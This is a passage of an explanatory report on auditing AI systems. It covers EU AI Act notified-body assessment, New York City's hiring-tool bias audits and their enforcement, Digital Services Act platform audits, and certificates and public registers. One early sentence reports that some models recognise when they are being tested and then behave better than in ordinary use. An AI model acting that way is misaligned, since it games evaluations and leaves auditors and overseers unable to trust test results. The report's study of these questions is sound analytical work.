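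Systems built on language models can also give different answers to the same input. The algorithms at pymetrics always returned the same score for the same game results, which allowed Bommasani and colleagues to calculate how each applicant would have done at every employer. A CV screener based on a chatbot might instead recommend the same borderline CV only 60% of the time, which would give two identical applicants a 48% chance of getting different results. An assessor who submits the CV once under each of two names could easily mistake this variation for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because of it. Assessors can address this by repeating each query many times and recording the exact version and settings, but this makes the test more expensive.

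A test is less informative if the developer knows the questions in advance, because the company can then correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the most advanced models, therefore recommends test environments that the audited company can neither observe nor influence. Some models can also recognise a test, according to a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, and may then behave better than in ordinary use.

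## Assessment by an authorised outside body before release

Under the AI Act, a developer can release a hiring tool without outside approval, but may need a certificate from a notified body before releasing a biometric system. The notified body can refuse to issue it. For example, suppose a developer wants to start selling a system in 2028 that compares every customer entering a shop with a list of suspected thieves. If the harmonised standards on data and accuracy are still missing, the developer must follow the procedure in Annex VII, which requires the certificate.

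### One system's route through Annex VII

A supplier may choose any notified body, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the supplier applies separately for assessment of its quality management system and its technical file. With each application, it declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. This stops a supplier from running several assessments at once and keeping the most lenient. A supplier could still apply elsewhere after a refusal, but Article 45 of the Act requires notified bodies to inform each other of refusals.

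The first application must list every AI system that the quality management system covers and include the technical file for each. Read literally, this requires a supplier with six products to submit six files, even if it is allowed to assess five of the products itself. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements and gives its reasons.

The notified body then checks the face-recognition system's technical file against the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. If the supplier reports one false match in 100,000 comparisons but tested mainly on well-lit portraits, the notified body can demand a new test on footage from shop cameras or run one itself.

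If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the developer and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and sets out any conditions on which it depends. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail.

Annex VII is strictest about training data. If the data do not meet the requirements, the assessing body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with them, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. A developer that trained its model on too few older women therefore cannot solve the problem by adding a warning to the instructions.

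Article 44 of the Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including decisions to issue a certificate. It does not specify who hears the appeal or who may bring one. The supplier can presumably challenge a refusal, but it is much less clear whether a customer the system misidentified could challenge the certificate.

After release, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and must give the supplier a report on each audit. Annex VII sets no interval between audits and does not require anyone to publish the reports. The supplier must also inform the notified body of any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, a decision that a developer makes alone if it assesses itself.

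### What the notified body does not examine

The notified body examines the supplier and its product but not the shop, and its right to enter premises does not extend to the shop. Some of the most important facts about face recognition depend on the shop, including the length of its list.

If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f and the list has N people on it, the chance that an innocent customer sets off an alarm is roughly:

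1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. With f at 1 in 100,000 and 500 people on the list, the chance is about 0.5%, so a shop with 2,000 innocent customers a day would have about 10 false alarms. If the shop joins a scheme that shares lists between retailers and its list grows to 5,000 people, it would have about 98 false alarms a day, even though the software has not changed and the supplier's test result is still correct.

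The notified body can partly deal with this problem by requiring the instructions to state a maximum length for the list, or by making such a limit a condition of the certificate. But it has no duty to visit shops and check that they respect the limit. It also does not assess whether the people on the list belong there, whether guards treat an alarm as proof of theft, or whether the shop has a lawful ground for scanning its customers.

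Surveillance audits let the notified body learn indirectly how the products perform in shops. Because the supplier must monitor its products after release, an auditor can ask whether it collects false-alarm figures from its customers and what it did when those figures were bad. A lack of such figures is also an important finding.

### How a body becomes authorised

An organisation that wants to become a notified body usually begins with accreditation. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. The law does not specify which standard that authority should use for Annex VII. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. A standard that covers only auditors of management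 systems would not fit, because Annex VII also requires someone to assess the technical file.

Even an accredited assessor must apply to a notifying authority before it can issue certificates under the AI Act. The notifying authority is the public body that each member state puts in charge of authorising assessors. The application describes the procedures and types of AI system for which the assessor claims to be competent. If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object.

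Under the Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, an assessor can also apply without accreditation if it proves its competence with other documents. The Commission and the other member states then have two months to object, compared with two weeks for an accredited assessor. The assessor may start work only if nobody objects in time or if the Commission, after consulting the member state and the assessor, decides that the authorisation is justified. The Commission publishes the list of notified bodies in the NANDO database.

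An assessor's authorisation covers only particular kinds of AI. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a list of codes for specifying them. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition each have a code, as does each group of regulated products. Other codes describe the technology, such as systems that process images and video. A body assessing the shop's system would probably need the codes for remote identification and for images. A body that has examined only voice analysis should not be able to certify the system.

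The list has no code for hiring tools, credit scoring or exam marking, so no assessor can become a notified body for these uses. A developer of a hiring tool therefore could not get an Annex VII certificate. The developer could hire a private auditor, but would still have to complete the self-assessment. If the Commission required outside assessment of hiring tools, it would first have to add a code and then wait for assessors to qualify.

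Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The organisation, its senior managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, although they may use such systems where their own operations require it. They also may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement, so a firm cannot advise a developer on its technical file and then approve that file.

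The notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. It can subcontract parts of an assessment only if the developer agrees, which gives the developer some say over who does the assessment. The notified body remains responsible for subcontracted work and must know enough to evaluate it.

A notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation of a body that stops meeting the conditions. If the member state does not act, the Commission can. After a withdrawal, the authority makes the body cancel or suspend certificates that it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Finding another body may be difficult in a field with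 very few of them.

### Accredited is not the same as notified

On 10 March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted the accreditation, which covers remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. That is an overstatement if it had been accredited but not notified, and the announcement does not mention notification.

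Two weeks later, a second certifier, BSI (2026), announced a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for biometric systems. This may refer to temporary accreditation under restrictive conditions, a category in the accreditor's rules (RvA, 2025). On *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, a page for potential customers, BSI offers "Accredited CE certification" and calls itself an accredited certification body, not a notified one.

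Both announcements are evidence that established certifiers want this work and that an official accreditor has judged them ready for it, at least provisionally in BSI's case. They do not show that either company can issue a certificate with legal effect under Annex VII. To confirm that, a developer should look up the assessor in NANDO and check that its listed codes match the system.

### The July 2026 changes for product assessors

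Many organisations already assess medical devices, lifts or radio equipment as notified bodies under other EU laws. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned of a shortage of organisations to review AI. The amendment tries to make better use of existing notified bodies.

An assessor can now apply once and be assessed once for authorisation under both the AI Act and a product law. It also needs only one authorisation under the AI Act, even if it works under several product laws. The main limitation is that the product law must itself provide for the single procedure. Some countries were planning to combine the work anyway. *Notification*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks and telecoms, says that the existing authorities for each product sector will take on the AI tasks unless German lawmakers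 decide otherwise.

The amendment also lets existing notified bodies assess high-risk AI in the products they cover before they are authorised under the AI Act. Their earlier authorisation must have included a check of their independence, competence and staff against the relevant parts of Article 31, including the requirement for experience with the relevant types of AI. A body that has long assessed lifts, for example, may have trouble showing that anyone checked its experience with AI.

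These bodies must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's recitals, the temporary power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before it is needed, when the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The operative article sets the application deadline but does not mention an end to the power, so a body that applied in time might continue while it waits for a decision. Notifying authorities will need to settle this, unless bodies apply early enough that it does not matter.

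The amendment also made product assessments more thorough. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own names, had criticised the original Act because some product procedures did not include an audit of the quality management system. They also criticised the Commission's proposed correction, which would have added the audit but dropped the requirement to examine the AI system itself in some cases. The final text requires both the audit and the examination. The notified body that assesses a hospital scanner with a tumour-detection component must therefore examine the developer's organisation as well as the component, and return for periodic audits.

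EU device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even when the device belongs to a high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI in such a device then falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules too, because high-risk classification depends on whether product law requires an outside assessment. A program made for one patient to guide a life-or-death treatment decision could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

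### When the AI Office is responsible

Article 75(1e), another part of the amendment, creates a separate arrangement for some large technology companies. It applies to high-risk systems that need outside assessment and fall under the AI Office's supervision. The AI Office generally supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the system's developer or by another company in the same group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

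Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to build a tool that detects anger in customers' voices. If the company has no complete set of standards to follow, it applies to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

The European Union did not specify how the Commission will select the notified body. The word "entrust" suggests that the Commission chooses, whereas the supplier of the shop's system chooses its own assessor. If the Commission does choose, the developer would still pay for the assessment but could not seek out a lenient assessor. This is probably the most useful feature of the arrangement, but it will affect few systems, because most developers of biometric systems do not make general-purpose models or run very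 large platforms.

### What an outsider adds, and who avoids one

The notified body has no sale to lose when a system fails, and it can compare evidence from different developers. For example, an engineer who has worked on only one face-recognition product may consider portraits an acceptable test set, but an assessor who has examined ten will know that other developers test on real camera footage.

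Jacobs and colleagues emphasise what happens after release. They argue that inspecting an AI system once is inconclusive if it keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Someone therefore has to check over time whether the developer notices and deals with problems. Annex VII provides for this through surveillance audits. The self-assessment procedure has no equivalent, so a developer can approve its own monitoring plan before release without an outsider ever checking whether it followed the plan.

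Where standards are missing, an outside assessor may have to decide whether one false match in 100,000 comparisons is "appropriate" without an agreed limit. Another notified body could reach a different conclusion, and the developer is free to choose between the two bodies. VDE, a German engineering association that also sells certification services, expects a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, to make assessments more consistent by defining their stages and the evidence for each requirement. That should help assessors ask for the same documents, but they could still disagree about whether the reported error rate is acceptable.

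High-risk AI systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III do not need assessment by a notified body, although Bundesnetzagentur wrongly states that one must take part whenever a system is high-risk. The certifiers' limited experience was a reasonable argument for starting gradually, but it does not show that the excluded uses are safer. A customer stopped by a guard at a shop door knows that something has happened and can complain, unlike most applicants rejected by a hiring tool. An independent check before release would therefore arguably be worth more in hiring than in shop security.

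Biometric developers may soon avoid notified bodies as well. Once the missing standards are published, developers that follow them in full can choose self-assessment, and many probably will. Notified bodies would then work mainly with developers that depart from the standards or want a certificate to show customers. Certifiers have to decide now whether to hire AI specialists for that work, without knowing how much of it there will be.

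## Independent audits of systems already in use

An auditor who examines a system a year after its release can study what happened, while an assessor working before release can examine only what the developer expects the system to do. For a hiring tool, the auditor can look at real applicants, the scores they received and what recruiters did with those scores, so the audit can cover the employer as well as the developer. The audit comes too late for people the tool has already wrongly rejected, and it does not decide whether anyone may sell the system. It usually produces an opinion on whether an organisation met its duties over a stated period, and the organisation can often carry on as before even if the opinion is bad.

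Two laws already require independent audits of systems in use. New York City has enforced its law on hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's largest online platforms published their first audits under the EU's law in 2024. Neither law uses the AI Act's definition of high-risk AI, but together they provide the best evidence so far of the effects of mandatory algorithm audits.

### How much confidence an opinion deserves

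Auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance, meaning how confident a reader can be in the opinion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to conclude, with high but not absolute confidence, that the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a breach, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a conclusion that the company complied.

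To decide how much work to do, auditors consider three risks, which also appear in the EU's draft rules for platform audits, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes them. Inherent risk is the chance that a breach arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors traditionally multiply them:

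audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a platform's design would break some duty, and a 40% chance that the platform's own checks would then miss it. That leaves a 20% chance of an undetected breach. An auditor who wants an audit risk of at most 5% can afford to miss a quarter of such breaches, while one who accepts 15% can miss three-quarters. (The figures are invented, and in practice auditors often just rate each risk as high or low.)

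The formula assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. When a duty is as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, more testing does not help, because the auditor does not know what to compare the results with.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in New York City unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The duty falls on the deployer rather than the software firm that built the tool, although the firm may arrange an audit for its customers.

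The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers jobs based at least partly at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to one. The law applies to screening applicants as well as to the final decision, but not to searching for people who have not applied.

The audit requirement also applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the supermarket chain needs an audit if its CV score counts for 40% of a decision and work history and a questionnaire count for 30% each. If it weights all three equally and never lets the score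 overrule the others, it doesn't need an audit, even though the same software scores the same applicants.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and compares the groups using the impact ratio. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The data normally come from the employer's own past use of the tool. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The pool can mix different kinds of job, which is a weakness because pooling hid disparities in individual positions in a study of pymetrics' hiring algorithms.

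Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may not guess anyone's race or sex. They may use test data if there are too few real cases, but the department does not define "too few".

The employer must post a summary on its website, or a link to one, showing:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
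- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose group is unknown

Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least 10 business days before the employer uses the tool on them. The department does not approve auditors. Anyone impartial can do the audit if they had no part in making, selling or using the tool and no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

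### What employers published

In late 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
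| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. This does not prove that any of the others broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have sent its notices by email. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell how many of the remaining employers failed to comply.

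The employers' replies to the researchers were inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The sample also over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates could be different for shop or warehouse work.

An impact ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign of discrimination in the United States, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

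Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff win. The data in *Null Compliance* are what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but they cannot prove it.

The documents were not much use to applicants either. Students looking for an audit report clicked through 19 pages on average, often without finding one. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Employers also left out 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

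### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

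The 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and learned nothing about the much larger group that had published none.

Otherwise, the department relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants seldom know whether a tool scored them and almost never know how much the score counted.

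The researchers at Cornell had understood the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track when annual audits are due, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had barely looked for any.

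The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and the firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. With data analysts, the department could do much more than read posted summaries, but it would still have to find the employers that post nothing.

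### Annual audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit covers all the Act's main duties, from handling reports of illegal content to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

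The auditor must have expertise in risk management and algorithms. It must not sell the platform other services on the same subjects in the year before or after the audit. It must not audit one platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform must give it access to all relevant data. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complies.

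Article 37(4), quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the report to state the period covered, what the auditor examined and how, the main findings and an opinion. There are three possible opinions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

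Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform must then carry them out or explain in an implementation report why it will not. It publishes the audit report and the implementation report but may remove confidential information.

In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. KPMG reports that 18 of the 19 received a negative overall opinion. The exception was Wikipedia. In the second round, whose results were published in late 2025, 19 of 21 services received negative opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive one.

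The conclusions on individual obligations were much milder. KPMG (2026), whose firm is one of the main auditors, compares the two rounds:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If each of 50 obligations had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, fewer than one platform in 20 would avoid a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one missing document from a platform that neglects most of its duties. The percentages add up to 100, so they evidently exclude the obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion, some of which were among the most important.

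### Where the auditors stopped

EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, declined to give a conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these provisions. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces the practice to guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The fear is understandable, but an auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission may know more.

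The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY used the text of the Act as its criteria, along with any definitions Meta had. For instance, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year. These definitions may be the most useful part of the reports, because outsiders can now argue that seven is too many. But an auditor that adopts the platform's definition can only check whether the platform follows its own rules.

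This can hide a problem completely. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that this option did not stay selected after users chose it on Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention this, and Holznagel suggests that it had never worked out whether the law requires the choice to be effective.

The auditors also did only limited testing. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY inspected one submission and confirmed that it triggered an automatic receipt. It could have sent many varied reports and measured how Facebook responded. In its YouTube audit, EY examined some documents and code for the recommendation system, but wrote that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's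 on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY's stated reason was that algorithms can be imprecise and biased, but Holznagel reasonably treats this as a reason to test them. The EU's detailed rules require such tests only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", which an auditor is unlikely to develop without examining the system closely.

On systemic risks, most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process, not whether it had found the right risks. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. Albert found that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but these auditors did not identify a particular launch that should have had an assessment.

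The auditors' best defence is that nobody had settled what counts as adequate risk management. They would have had to set the standard themselves, and two firms might have set different ones. Holznagel accepts this and considers it an advantage, because regulators and courts could draw on the competing interpretations. He is probably right about straightforward duties such as acknowledging reports. It is harder to see how an accounting firm could decide how much risk to an election is acceptable. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing systemic risks, but measuring a risk better does not determine how much of it is acceptable.

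The case of X, formerly Twitter, shows that even a stricter audit may change little. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions even on matters the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

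### AI inside large platforms

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives these audits a second use. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the "first point of entry" for assessing it will be the platform's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and annual audit under the Digital Services Act. This wording appears in a recital, which explains a law's purpose but does not create duties. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the few systems that required outside assessment before release still do.

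The aim is to avoid making a company document the same risks twice. But if LinkedIn built in a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office would start from audits in which LinkedIn's auditor has so far given no assurance on the design or operation of its algorithms. Even a positive audit opinion on the platform's duties under the Digital Services Act would not show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements on data or accuracy.

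Under the same recital, authorities also need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. If the company refused, the AI Office could still read the published audit report, but it would presumably have to request the underlying evidence again using its own powers.

### Why the results differ

All 19 platforms due for a first audit under the Digital Services Act published one, compared with 18 of 391 employers in New York City. The main reason is probably that the Commission decides which platforms the Act covers and publishes their names, so a missing report is obvious. In New York City, each employer decides whether the city's law covers it, based on internal procedures that nobody else can see. The AI Act could have the same weakness, because developers classify their own systems.

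New York City set more specific criteria than the EU. Its rules prescribe the calculation, so a reader can compare two employers and an official can check the arithmetic. The trade-off is a narrow audit, which covers only race and sex, not age, disability or whether the tool picks good workers. The EU's audits covered much broader questions, but the EU left the criteria to auditors, who largely left them to the platforms.

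The intended readers also differ. Local Law 144 depends on job seekers avoiding employers with bad results, but few people looking for work can be so selective, even if they find the report. Reports under the Digital Services Act are mainly for the Commission, which has the staff to read hundreds of pages. The UK's Online Safety Act links reports more closely to enforcement. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* explains that the regulator, Ofcom, can require a report by a "skilled person" to help it investigate a possible breach. In the EU, auditors have often cited an investigation as their reason for withholding a conclusion.

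Neither law attaches an automatic penalty to a bad audit. An employer in New York City can post an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may be sued for discrimination. A platform can reject its auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but based the decision on its own investigation. It had not yet ruled on the systemic risk failures that FTI had reported a year earlier.

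## Certificates, public registers and reassessment after changes

A company that passes an assessment usually wants to advertise it, and most people who rely on the advertisement never see the evidence behind it. A shop manager choosing a face-recognition system will look at the certificate rather than the technical file, perhaps three years after the notified body signed the certificate. By then, the supplier will probably have changed the software many times.

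### What a useful certificate states

Annex VII of the EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires a notified body's certificate and its annexes to contain the basic details, the conclusions, and all information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity and, where applicable, controlling it in use. That clause is so broad that a notified body could satisfy it with two pages or fifty. The table compares what a buyer needs with what the Act names explicitly, using invented entries for the shop's system.

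| What a buyer needs | Example | Does the Act name it? |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.1, with the matching model of March 2028 | Identification, but not the version |
| Intended use | Comparing customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves | No |
| Standard applied | EN 18286 for quality management; the assessor's own criteria for accuracy | No |
| Tests and results | One false match in 100,000 comparisons, on footage from shop cameras | Only the conclusions |
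| Conditions and exclusions | Lists of up to 500 people; not for outdoor cameras | Conditions only |
| Assessor | The notified body's name and number | In the developer's declaration |
| Expiry | 14 March 2032 | Yes |

The test results matter most to the buyer, and a notified body could easily leave them out. It might certify that the system's accuracy is appropriate without giving the false-match rate, so the shop could not work out how many false alarms to expect. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would leave most of the table blank, because it covers a company's management and not its product.

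A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five years for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can extend it for further periods of the same length after a reassessment. A supplier that updates its software every fortnight will release about 104 updates in four years. A supplier must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, but the supplier first judges which changes those are.

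### Four claims of compliance

Outsiders may also see two claims that the developer itself makes, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking. The "certification" that Australia proposed in guardrail 10 would have been a fourth kind of claim.

| Claim | Who makes it | How long it lasts | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The developer | No expiry, but the developer must keep it up to date | A named company takes responsibility for a particular system |
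| CE marking | The developer | No expiry | The developer claims to meet every EU law that requires the marking |
| Notified body's certificate | The notified body | Up to four or five years | An independent body examined the system and approved it |
| Australian "certification" | The developer, a third party or the government | Until the next periodic assessment, at an unspecified interval | Very little, unless the advertisement named the assessor |

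The CE marking is the claim most people will see, but it gives them the least information. It has no date or version, and it does not show which laws apply. A hospital scanner already carries the marking under medical device law, and the marking will look the same once the scanner's AI also has to comply with the AI Act. Any advertising that mentions the marking must also give the number of the notified body, if one took part in the assessment.

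The marking is more useful to traders and officials. A distributor must check that a high-risk system has the marking and a copy of the declaration before selling it. A market surveillance authority can act against a system that lacks either one without first showing that the system is inaccurate or biased.

Some systems can lawfully be used before their assessment is finished. Under Article 46, an authority can temporarily authorise a particular system for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police can start using a system and apply for authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

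### What the EU database shows

Before releasing a high-risk system with a listed use, the developer must normally register it in an EU database that the public can search. The entry for a hiring tool will contain:

- the developer's name and contact details
- the tool's trade name and intended purpose
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- the member states where it is available, and whether the developer has stopped selling it or recalled it
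- the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use

If a notified body took part, the entry also gives the certificate's number and expiry date and includes a scanned copy.

The instructions for use are probably the most valuable item, because Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A journalist could compare the accuracy claimed for two hiring tools without contacting either developer. The technical file, the test reports and the risk assessment stay private. The form also has no separate field for the version, so a reader may not know which version the accuracy figure describes.

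An applicant may have trouble finding the right entry because private employers do not register the systems they use. The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but Article 26 does not require it to name the product. A public authority that uses a hiring tool, such as a city council, must register that use, link it to the developer's entry and summarise its assessment of the effects on people's rights. It may not use a high-risk tool that is missing from the database.

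The database omits AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as the tumour detector in the hospital scanner. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section leave out the description of the system's data and logic, the certificate details and the instructions for use.

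The European Union's July 2026 amendment shortened the form for developers who claim the exemption in Article 6(3), but did not change the form for high-risk systems. The shorter form no longer includes the list of member states. Regulators may use the database to choose which claims of exemption to check, but an official in Portugal, for example, can no longer search it for the exempt systems on sale there.

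### Do public marks inform people?

A certification mark can mislead. In the early years of online shopping, the US organisation TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let the sites display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor. This service ran automated tests that downloaded programs from each site and gave it a new email address to see how much spam followed. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

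The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. SiteAdvisor tested for spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe mainly certified privacy practices. This mismatch is a fair defence of TRUSTe's staff but a less convincing one of the seal, since many visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe. BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value in Edelman's data.

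Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A seal is worth most to a site that people have reason to distrust, so bad sites are especially keen to get one. Suppose that bad sites are r times as likely to apply as good sites, and that the certifier passes every good applicant but also a share m of the bad ones. Then:

odds that a certified site is bad = r × m × odds that any site is bad

If bad sites are four times as likely to apply as good ones and the certifier catches half of them, r × m is 2, so a certified site has twice the usual odds of being bad. The certifier would need to catch more than three-quarters of the bad applicants for certified sites to have lower odds of being bad than usual. In Edelman's data, r × m was a little over 2.

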